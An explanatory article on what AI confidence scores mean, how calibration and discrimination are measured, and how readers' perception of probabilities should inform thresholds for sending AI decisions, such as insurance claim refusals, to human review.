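# How people interpret AI probabilities and confidence scores, and how this should set the threshold for human review

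## What an AI confidence score means and how it sends a case to a person

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output to estimate how likely that output is to be correct. Businesses use these scores to divide work between software and staff, mostly for economic reasons. A rule compares each score with a threshold, and the case either goes through automatically or goes to a human reviewer, who decides it. A firm that handles a million documents a year cannot have people check them all, but good scores let it focus its checking on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

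The rules tend to be short. For Azure Content Understanding, a service that extracts data from documents, Microsoft suggests sending an invoice to manual review if the total has a confidence below 0.80, with a higher threshold for a field like a contract's end date and a lower one for a comments field. The document company Box does something similar with certificates of insurance. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a Box vice president on software that picks the next step for each certificate and passes the less confident cases to reviewers. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026), written for Microsoft, reports that a large insurer cut its human review burden by nearly half after it began routing by confidence. That figure comes from the seller, and the insurer would also want to know how many wrong values now go through unseen.

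Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide household claims. The system reads the claim file and the policy, then gives a decision with a confidence score. The insurer's rule sends every decision below 90% to a claims examiner. The system decides with 93% confidence that a claim for water damage from a burst pipe is "not covered", so the refusal goes to the policyholder without anyone at the company reading the file. If the cutoff had been 95%, an examiner would have read the file first. This cutoff is the escalation threshold. It can be expressed as a confidence of 90%, below which a case goes to a reviewer, or as an error risk of 10%, above which it does.

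Whether 90% is a sensible place for the bar depends on what the 93% means, and that is less obvious than it looks.

### The probability of an event and the chance of being right

A predicted probability is the system's estimate of how likely some event or condition is, for instance that the policy covers the loss. A confidence score is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. If the system puts the probability of cover at 0.07, it may answer "not covered" with 93% confidence. Someone who reads the 0.07 as low confidence in that answer is mistaken, because the system's confidence that the loss is not covered is high.

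People mistake a low probability for low confidence often enough that vendors warn about it. *Document Review With Unsiloed and TypeSafe Jev* (Unsiloed AI, 2026) explains that a value of 0.04 from Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, means a 4% probability of "yes" and is therefore a strong "no". The programmer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's rival product whether a picture with the file name "two-pelicans" contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0, the most confident "no" the format allows (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026).

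When a system answers a yes-or-no question with whichever answer is more probable, its confidence in that answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of "yes". Confidence can therefore never fall below 50%, and a rule that sends cases to review "below 0.5 confidence" would never send any. Under the insurer's 90% rule, an examiner should see every claim whose predicted probability of cover is between 0.10 and 0.90. The formula can give the wrong confidence if the cut-off for "yes" has been moved from 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.30, a claim at 0.40 is labelled "covered", and the chance that this answer is right is 40%, although the formula gives 60%.

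A confidence score for data extracted from a document concerns whether the software read the page correctly, not whether the page itself is correct. In *Azure Content Understanding* (Baeke, 2026), Microsoft's service read a sample invoice and returned the invoice number 2026-0147, a confidence of 0.989 and the number's coordinates on the page. Unsiloed AI gives the example of a medication list that clearly says "10 tablets" of ibuprofen, three times a day. Software can read that line perfectly and pass on a dangerous dose. Similarly, a 99% confidence score for the total on a plumber's bill doesn't show whether the bill is honest or whether the insurance policy covers it.

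A score can also apply to a smaller unit than the one people care about. LandingAI, which sells document-reading software, suggests letting a document skip review when every chunk of it meets the threshold. If a claim file has twenty fields, each right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all twenty are right in about 82% of files.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the insurer pulls 1,000 past decisions and has senior examiners determine the right answer to each. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll assume the system used only four scores.

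| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 93% | 400 | 372 | 93% | 0 points |
| 99% | 300 | 291 | 97% | 2 points |

Calibration is agreement between the first column and the fourth. A perfectly calibrated score would show no gaps: decisions marked 80% would be right 80% of the time, and so on down the table. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the outputs into bins by their score, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of outputs in it:

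$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here that is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.041, an average gap of about four percentage points. The average is small, but the gaps are almost entirely in the two lowest rows, which go to the examiners when the threshold is 90%. An examiner who takes the scores at face value will expect 80 errors among the 300 escalated claims, but there will be 115.

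Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Answers with a score of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, close to the 100% that score implies, but those with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A single correction factor, called a "temperature", makes all the scores less or more extreme together. Applying it removed about a third of the calibration error, and 50 labelled messages were enough to fit it.

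Discrimination, a different property, is how well the score separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The scores in the table have an AUROC of about 0.81.

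Calibration can improve without any change in AUROC. If the insurer replaces the stated confidence in each row with the observed share of correct decisions, so that "60%" becomes "45%" and "80%" becomes "70%", the calibration error drops to zero, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the cases has not changed. A system that assigned 84.8% confidence to every decision would also be perfectly calibrated, since 848 of the 1,000 decisions are correct. But it would not help decide which claims an examiner should see, because every threshold would escalate either all of them or none.

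Routing therefore depends first on discrimination. In the table, a threshold of 90% sends 300 cases to an examiner, including 115 of the 152 wrong decisions. This works only because the errors cluster at the low end of the scores. Calibration matters when somebody wants to read an error rate off the score without checking a thousand files, or to use the same threshold for a new kind of claim. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) argues that a calibrated score keeps its meaning from one setting to the next, while a poorly calibrated one will probably need fresh labelled data at each new deployment.

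### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a multiple-choice question is answered with a single letter, the confidence score can be the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed letters add up to 1. For open-ended answers, one option is to use the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This is less reliable, because a sentence can be very predictable English and still be factually wrong.

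Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no access to the model's internals. For example, if a model is asked the same question ten times and gives the same answer seven times, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. The drawback is that each case takes ten times as much computation.

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Burleigh added a field to the output format with the instruction "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" and a scale from 0 to 100. The field came after the judgment so that the model had to give its answer before rating it. A model can also express its confidence in words such as "probably", which then have to be converted into numbers based on how human raters interpret them.

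Azure Content Understanding instead uses a separate confidence model, trained for the purpose, to score each field that the language model extracts. Filcik writes that the score "isn't the language model reporting how sure it feels", because language models are overconfident about their own answers. Microsoft (2026) reports that an update to the confidence model raised its accuracy, measured by AUROC, by up to 14% in internal tests. The score is therefore better at separating correct readings from incorrect ones, but AUROC doesn't measure whether fields scored 0.93 are right 93% of the time. Filcik credits the insurer's good result to calibrating the scores on real, representative documents.

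*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all of these confidence scores except those from a separately trained model. The study ran 23 versions of open models from five families on the same 1,000 factual questions in each of seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedging words, and percentages that the model stated outright. The average calibration error for token probabilities was 0.11, but it rose to 0.28 when the model had to phrase a hedged answer along with its choice. The stated percentages favoured multiples of five, and some fell below 25% on questions with four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

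In a follow-up where mid-sized models wrote free answers instead of choosing from options, the top two measures switched places. Hedging words had an error of 0.490, and token probabilities had an error of 0.537. With either measure, confidence and accuracy were about fifty percentage points apart on average, which is too large a gap to base a review queue on.

It is unclear how far this ranking applies to other models and tasks. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and calibration improved with size. Burleigh found a calibration error of only 0.042 for the percentages stated by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. But that task used easier yes-or-no questions, and the model was right about 92% of the time, so habitually saying "90" would have produced a low error. Stated percentages may well have ranked last because the models were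 fairly small and the questions had four options. The result for free answers seems more reliable because Terranova and colleagues give a reason for it: average token probability tracks fluency.

They also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, generally improved the discrimination of token probabilities and repeated sampling but worsened their calibration. A newer, more helpful version of a model can therefore be better at ranking cases by confidence while its scores match its actual accuracy less closely. An insurer that upgrades its model and keeps its old threshold would not notice this change until it checked the new scores against outcomes.

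Token probabilities are often unavailable. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface does not expose them and that OpenAI switches them off for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. A buyer without them can pay for repeated sampling, ask the model for a percentage, or use a product that supplies its own score.

### When every score is close to 1

Burleigh's study shows how confidence scores that hardly vary affect a threshold. It was set at Khan Academy, an education non-profit where an AI grader judges from a conversation whether a student has understood a piece of high-school mathematics. Three small models each made 2,100 yes-or-no judgments and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each one. Judgments with scores below a threshold went to a larger model, but the same mechanism could send them to a person. Three human experts had rated every case, and the study treated their majority verdict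 as correct.

| Small model | Accuracy | AUROC | Different scores used | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 | 0.097 |

The Gemini model gave only three different confidence values across 2,100 judgments, all near the top of the scale. Its average confidence was 0.994 where the human experts agreed with each other and 0.980 where they did not, yet it was wrong about one time in ten. Its calibration error, 0.097, is not much larger than GPT-5.4 nano's and might look acceptable in a summary, but its scores give almost no basis for choosing a threshold. Burleigh had to raise the threshold to 0.99 to send a useful share of cases, 13%, to the larger model, and the combined system still graded measurably worse than the larger model alone.

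GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, was underconfident, so a threshold of 0.80 escalated 47% of its judgments. The threshold chosen for Claude Haiku was only slightly lower, at 0.77, but it escalated just 7%. A company that copies "review below 0.80" from another system therefore can't assume it will have a similar review workload.

The scores also did worst on the cases that were hardest for people. On the one in ten judgments where the experts split two to one, Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.876 where they were unanimous, and Gemini's fell to 0.512, about the same as chance. Some of this drop comes from the way the scores were tested, since a two-to-one verdict is a weak standard of truth and the model's doubt may have been reasonable. Still, an insurer would surely most want the score to work on disputed claims.

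### Products that return a probability, and the cut-off of 0.50

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began selling "decision models", which answer a fixed question about an input with a probability and write no text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) traces the trend to TypeSafe's Jev and lists competitors from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) adds Google's Gemini Decision 1. The database company Snowflake also has one, and its *Cortex AI Functions* lists sending results to automated action, human review or a fallback among the main uses.

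OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, became generally available on 22 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it is meant for the many small choices inside a workflow, such as how to classify an input or where to route a request, and is up to ten times as fast as the underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, in ordinary use. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) describes the three kinds of question the API answers. For a "predicate" question, it returns the probability that a condition is true. For a "choice" question, it picks one of several options and gives a probability for each. For a "score" question, it rates the input on ordered levels and returns the average level, weighted by probability.

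The insurer could use a predicate, a choice or a rating, and would need to read each number differently. "Does the policy cover this loss?" is a predicate, and 0.07 is a confident no. "Covered, partly covered or not covered?" is a choice, and the winning option might have a probability of only 0.40, which makes it more likely to be wrong than right. A severity rating of 2.3 is a position on a scale and can't be converted directly into a chance of error.

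Turning a probability into a yes or no requires a cut-off, and the default is 0.50. Husain and Saha, who tested six decision models on spotting mistakes in 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals, warn against using the default without checking it. In their example, a model gives every faulty log a score of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. The model has perfect discrimination, so a cut-off of 0.30 would sort every log correctly, but a cut-off of 0.50 would catch none of the faulty ones. The default suits a model whose probabilities are calibrated and a task where both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Few claims departments would consider wrongly refusing a family and wrongly paying a plumber equally serious.

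The default cut-off of 0.50 determines only which answer the system gives. Deciding whether a person should review that answer requires a separate escalation threshold, so a company that adopts only the default has not set up any review.

OpenAI tells developers, in a guide that Levin quotes, to set thresholds using labelled examples from their own application. Levin adds that before anyone uses stored records as labels, they should check that the records cover the same question the model is asked and that they are correct. An insurer's payment records could easily fail the first check, because they show which claims it paid, and some of those will have been goodwill payments on losses that the policy did not cover.

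### One claim and the group it belongs to

The 93% on the burst-pipe claim has to mean that 93% of decisions like this one are correct. The claim is either covered or it isn't, and nobody will decide it repeatedly, so the score can't be a success rate for that claim alone. Some vendors explain their scores as a rate across similar cases. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* tells customers of its detector for AI-written text that 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents.

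A score's meaning depends on which cases count as "similar". In the earlier example, 372 of the 400 decisions marked 93% were correct. Suppose that 300 of the decisions were based on typed paperwork and 288 of those were correct, while the other 100 were based on handwritten forms and 84 of those were correct. The score is perfectly calibrated across all 400, but accuracy is 96% for typed files and 84% for handwritten ones, which is below the insurer's bar. Both 93% and 84% are valid estimates for a handwritten claim marked 93%, because each describes a different group that the claim belongs to.

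Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Outcome Indistinguishability* why finer grouping does not settle what a score means for one person. When a system knows only a few facts about each person, people fall into a small number of types, and we can count outcomes within each type. Modern systems take in so much detail that each person becomes a type of one, which leaves no group to count over. Even if every case has its own true probability, outcomes alone cannot reveal it, or even show whether the true values were ever anything other than 0 and 1.

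One can ask for calibration within many overlapping groups at once, a property called multi-calibration, which Dwork and colleagues connect to their own standard for a good predictor. For the insurer, this means checking the table again for handwritten files, flood claims, and any other group it has reason to worry about and enough past decisions to measure.

### Who reads the number

At the insurer, three people's understanding of the score affects what happens to a claim. One is the operations manager, who reads scores in bulk and uses them to set the threshold. If the manager takes "80%" to mean that one decision in five is wrong, when the table shows three in ten, the mistake affects every claim the threshold is applied to, and nobody can detect it from a single file.

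The examiner reads the score on one claim at a time, and only for claims that fell below the threshold. At this stage, the important quantity is the examiner's perceived probability, which is the chance of being correct that a reader infers from the number or wording on the screen. It may differ from the stated 60%, which may itself differ from the 45% that the records support. Experiments on this subject try to measure comprehension, or how closely a reader's understanding matches what the score means. This includes understanding both which event the number refers to and how large the chance is.

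The end user is the policyholder, who receives a decision that no reviewer has seen. The letter may mention the 93% confidence score or say only that the policy does not cover the loss, and the policyholder then accepts the refusal or disputes it. With the review threshold at 90%, 700 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are decided without review, and 37 of those decisions are wrong. Nobody will correct these errors unless the policyholders question them.

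## How people read numerical probabilities

A policyholder who reads "93% confidence" in a letter can misread the number in two ways. They may misunderstand what it measures, for instance by thinking the software could read 93% of the claim file. Or they may know it is the chance that the decision is correct but still perceive it as closer to 80% or 99%. A person can make either mistake without the other, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

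### What the percentage refers to

Americans have seen the chance of rain given as a percentage in weather forecasts since 1965. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what such a forecast means. They offered three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when the weather is like today's.

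About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meaning meteorologists intend. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain "30% of the time". When asked for the worst of the three answers, Europeans most often picked the correct one. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

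Most of them understood the number itself and correctly restated it as "3 in 10" or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. But they didn't know the reference class, the set of cases over which the percentage is counted. A forecast for a single day doesn't mention one, so people assume whatever seems natural, and someone planning a walk wants to know when and where it will rain.

People who had lived with rain percentages for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (the correlation was 0.2). An expert at the Dutch weather service told the researchers that even meteorologists gave conflicting answers. The psychologist Susan Joslyn also says, in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), that many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20%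 of the time.

This confusion may do little harm when people are deciding whether to take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take one on an hour's errand. The average threshold was 56% among people who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to area.

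A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, so they believed they were certain to get a side effect they might never have.

People interpret AI confidence scores in similarly varied ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs that labelled a chatbot's answers about a medicine with scores such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't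 need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but some of these readings would clearly lead to bad decisions. A refusal of cover is either right or wrong, so a policyholder who thinks it is "93% accurate" may look for a small slip in the details and never question the refusal itself. Someone who takes 93% as proof that a person checked the decision has even less reason to question it, although no reviewer has seen the file.

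Readers sometimes wrongly assume that a number is a probability. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-written text, considers an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" next to a student's essay. Most people would conclude that there is a 98% chance that AI wrote it. But the number could instead be the estimated share of sentences that look AI-written, a measure of similarity, or a rank within some collection of essays, and the instructor can't tell which from the percent sign alone.

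### Base rates

Even a number that is a probability can be the answer to a different question. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard example of breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

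$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 0.07$$

Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it, so about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. When asked for this percentage, physicians often say 80%, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. They are neglecting the base rate, which is how common cancer is among all the women tested.

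*Who Wrote This?* applies the same reasoning to essays. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays and a detector flags 95 of those 100. Its maker can truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of AI writing. But if it also flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, that adds 495 false alarms, and AI wrote only about 16% of the flagged essays.

A calibrated confidence score already accounts for the base rate, so an examiner who lowers it because refusals are rare corrects for the base rate twice. But the score can mislead if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the insurer calibrated its scores on claims, half of which were not covered, and then used the system for a new policy under which only a tenth are not covered. A 93% confidence in "not covered" means odds of about 13 to 1. The new mix divides those odds by nine. If the evidence in the files is otherwise as informative as before, the refusal has only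 about a 60% chance of being right, and neither the examiner nor the policyholder could tell this from the score.

von Felten and colleagues tested how an AI's own bias affects people's use of base rates. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after telling them that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. Each person judged 60 cases with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. They gave an answer before seeing the advice and could change it afterwards.

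At first people chose dengue less often than a cold, as the base rates suggest, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. After seeing the dengue-heavy model's advice, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold were twice as high as with the balanced model. Over many cases, they also came to choose dengue more often before seeing the advice on each new case. They were still wary of this model. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model.

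The experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because dengue was far more common in the cases than it is in Europe, and choosing dengue was often correct. But it suggests that people can absorb an AI's distorted estimates of how common something is even while they reject much of its advice. An examiner who sees hundreds of AI decisions a week could likewise pick up a false sense of how often claims fail.

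### A forecast and the uncertainty about it

Some systems also show how uncertain the estimate itself is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, separate the likelihood of an event from the uncertainty around that prediction. Two claims might both have an estimated 80% chance of being covered, but if one estimate rests on 20 similar claims and the other on 2,000, the first is much less certain.

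Nurses and ward managers found this distinction hard to read from a chart. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The tool showed the predicted daily need for nurses as a line and, in some versions, the range of plausible values as a lighter band around it. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast. An information button opened a note explaining this in plain language.

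The researchers asked which days needed action, which had the lowest demand, and which had the most or least uncertain forecasts. They scored answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for choosing wrong days and for missing right ones. Participants scored at least 0.94 on identifying the days that needed action, but 0.38 and 0.31 on the two questions about uncertainty. Many mistook the size of the forecast for its uncertainty, looking for the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of comparing its width.

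People made this mistake even after reading the note. This casts some doubt on the idea that one added sentence about the reference class would easily reduce misunderstanding of rain forecasts, which Gigerenzer and colleagues expected but did not test. The two cases differ, since a sentence about "3 days out of 10" is easier to take in than instructions for reading a band. The nursing study also had no version with bands but no note, so the note may have helped somewhat without eliminating the mistake.

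The bands made the staff less confident in their decisions, with an average rating of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the plain forecast. Their confidence had no clear relation to how well they answered, so the drop did not seem to reflect appropriate caution. One participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty, and an examiner who sees "80%, plus or minus 12" on a claim might ask the same.

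### How large the number seems

Suppose the reader knows exactly what the score refers to. Their perceived probability may still be higher or lower than the stated one, and psychologists often describe the difference with a formula that is linear in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *c* is the stated score and *v* is the perceived probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below.

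The number *b* is the reader's baseline trust, which raises their reading of every score if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The number *w* is their sensitivity to differences between scores. A reader with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. If *w* is between 0 and 1, high and low scores seem closer together than they are. If *w* is 0, the reader ignores the score, and if *w* is negative, they trust the AI less when it is more confident.

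Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, used this formula to study how 200 people recruited online interpreted an AI's confidence and how they changed their minds. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so only the score could help them.

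The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. In the standard condition, answers with scores above 50% were mostly correct and those with scores below 50% were mostly wrong. The best cutoff between correct and wrong answers was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident AI. In the reversed condition, the AI was more likely to be correct when its confidence was low.

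| Condition | Accuracy of participants' judgments, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 | Baseline trust *b*, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.61 to 0.27 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 0.62 to −1.9 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 0.57 to 2.5 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 0.60 to 0.45 |

People quickly learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI. Li and Steyvers modelled this as learning from prediction errors. After each trial, the model subtracts the perceived probability from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and moves *b* by a fraction of the difference. It adjusts *w* in the same way, but multiplies the difference by the log-odds of the stated score, so a score of 50% doesn't change *w*.

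For example, suppose the overconfident AI states 90%, the participant perceives an 89% chance that it is right, and it turns out to be wrong. With the average learning rates in that condition, *b* falls from 0.60 to about 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to about 0.59. After this one mistake, the participant reads a stated 50% as about 55%, down from 65%.

Participants found the reversed scale much harder to learn. With it, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. The non-learners on the reversed scale ended with an average *w* of 0.01, which means they had stopped using the score without learning that it worked backwards.

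Reversed scales also occur outside the laboratory. When a claims screen shows the predicted probability of cover next to each decision, the examiner has to read a high number as support for an approval but as evidence against a refusal.

#### What people assume at the start

Before participants learned anything about the AI, their average *b* was 0.60 and their average *w* was 0.69. These values roughly describe how a new reader interprets a score. A stated 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Multiplying by 0.69 and adding 0.60 gives 0.02, which is a perceived probability of about 50%. A stated 50% has log-odds of 0, which becomes 0.60, or about 65%. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which becomes 2.12, or about 89%.

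A reader with these values perceives low scores as much higher than stated and takes high scores almost at face value. Perceived and stated probabilities are equal at about 87%. An examiner at the insurer who read scores this way would take a stated 60% as about 71%, although only 45% of the decisions with that score are correct.

People varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.56 for *b* and 1.8 for *w*. With *b* at 0.60, a reader whose *w* is one standard deviation above the average perceives a stated 90% as more than 99%, while a reader one standard deviation below perceives it as about 14%. If *w* follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, roughly a third of people started out trusting the AI less when it was more confident. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the model estimated each person's starting point from a series of yes-or-no answers.

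The spread also means that the curve for an average reader differs from the average of all readers' curves. If *b* and *w* vary independently, the average perceived probability for a stated 90% is about 70%, compared with the 89% above. Readers with a low or negative *w* lower the average a lot, but readers with a high *w* can raise it only a little because no perceived probability can exceed 100%. Anyone using the curve to adjust a threshold would have to decide which figure they need.

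There are other reasons not to apply these values directly to an insurer. Participants counted dots for a bonus of one cent per correct answer, and they couldn't check the AI's work. The AI was right half the time, while the insurer's system is right in about 85% of cases. Participants also never stated a percentage, so their perceived probabilities come entirely from the model.

The learning results are probably also optimistic. Li and Steyvers kept the scores of correct and wrong answers far apart to make learning easier, and even in the standard condition an answer marked 70% was right more than 99% of the time. Participants therefore learned a cutoff score for accepting answers. Learning that decisions marked 80% are right 70% of the time would be harder. Most examiners also don't find out within a second whether the AI was correct.

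### When the score accompanies an accusation

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that people departed further from an AI's predictions when the AI was more confident. This appears to contradict any curve on which perceived probability rises with the stated score.

The 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, some true and some containing lies. For several topics, participants knew that the writer might have lied to get more money from an insurer. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each statement on a slider from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and participants then gave their own judgment on an identical slider. Half were told the AI was 54% accurate, and the other half were told it was 89% accurate.

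The main measure was the distance between the two sliders, which can grow even when people become more convinced by the AI. Someone who answers 50% when the AI's confidence is 55% is 5 points away. If they answer 70% when the AI's confidence is 95%, they are 25 points away, even though they are more confident in its verdict. The table gives rough estimates of where participants put their sliders, based on the average distances in the study's supplement. It uses the middle of each band of AI confidence and expresses people's judgments as confidence in the AI's verdict.

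| AI's confidence in its verdict | "Deceptive", 54% accurate AI | "Deceptive", 89% accurate AI | "Truthful", 54% accurate AI | "Truthful", 89% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49% | 47% | 61% | 63% |
| 65% | 49% | 53% | 65% | 69% |
| 75% | 53% | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| 85% | 57% | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| 95% | 56% | 69% | 72% | 80% |

In every column, people agreed more with the AI when it was very confident than when it was undecided, but their agreement rose much less than its confidence did. The log-odds formula produces this pattern when *w* is well below 1, so the larger gaps at high confidence are consistent with it.

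The differences between the columns are a bigger problem for a single curve, because no single pair of values for *b* and *w* can fit all four. When the AI was 95% confident, people's confidence in its verdict ranged from 56% to 80%, depending on the verdict and how accurate they believed the AI to be. They were more reluctant to accept "deceptive" than "truthful" at every level of AI confidence.

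Participants had also read the statement and formed an opinion of it, so these judgments do not reflect the score alone. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its score. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and are aware of the social consequences of a false accusation.

It was reasonable for people to discount the AI with 54% accuracy, since it was barely better than a coin toss. But they trusted all of the more accurate AI's verdicts too little. Its AUROC was 0.90 on its own, while people who saw its predictions reached only 0.76. Ignoring the difference between 65% and 95% confidence didn't make their judgments worse, because the confidence levels were assigned at random and a higher one didn't mean that a verdict was more likely to be right.

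An insurer therefore can't assume that examiners read scores on refusals or suspected fraud the same way they read scores on approvals. It would need to measure a separate curve for each kind of decision, and probably new ones whenever it tells staff that the system has become more accurate.

### Professionals and risk categories

Experienced professionals can make all of these mistakes too. Physicians confuse the two conditional probabilities in cancer screening, and experienced shift planners misread the uncertainty bands. Professionals also disagree about what risk words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. They may have been judging the probability by its consequences, since even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is high for someone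 on the slope. A claims examiner might do the same with a 10% chance of error in a claim on a family's home.

Many organisations sort scores into bins such as "low", "medium" and "high" so that staff don't have to interpret a number. The meaning of each bin depends on how many bins there are and where their boundaries lie. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which two tools assessed the same man's risk of committing another sexual offence. A tool with three categories rated him "high-risk", and one with five categories rated him "average risk". The tools may also have estimated his risk differently, but a judge can't tell from the labels how much of the difference comes from the categories.

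A category can also measure something other than the size of a risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for substances that cause cancer. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. An insurer could cause the same confusion with a label like "high confidence" if some staff thought it described the quality of the evidence and others the chance of being right.

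Bins also hide differences between the cases inside them. Suppose the insurer labels every score of 80% or more "high confidence". In its sample of 1,000 decisions, 900 would get that label, and 803 of those (89%) are correct. But only 70% of the 200 decisions with a score of exactly 80% are correct. An examiner who has learned from experience that "high confidence" decisions are right about nine times in ten will trust those 200 too much.

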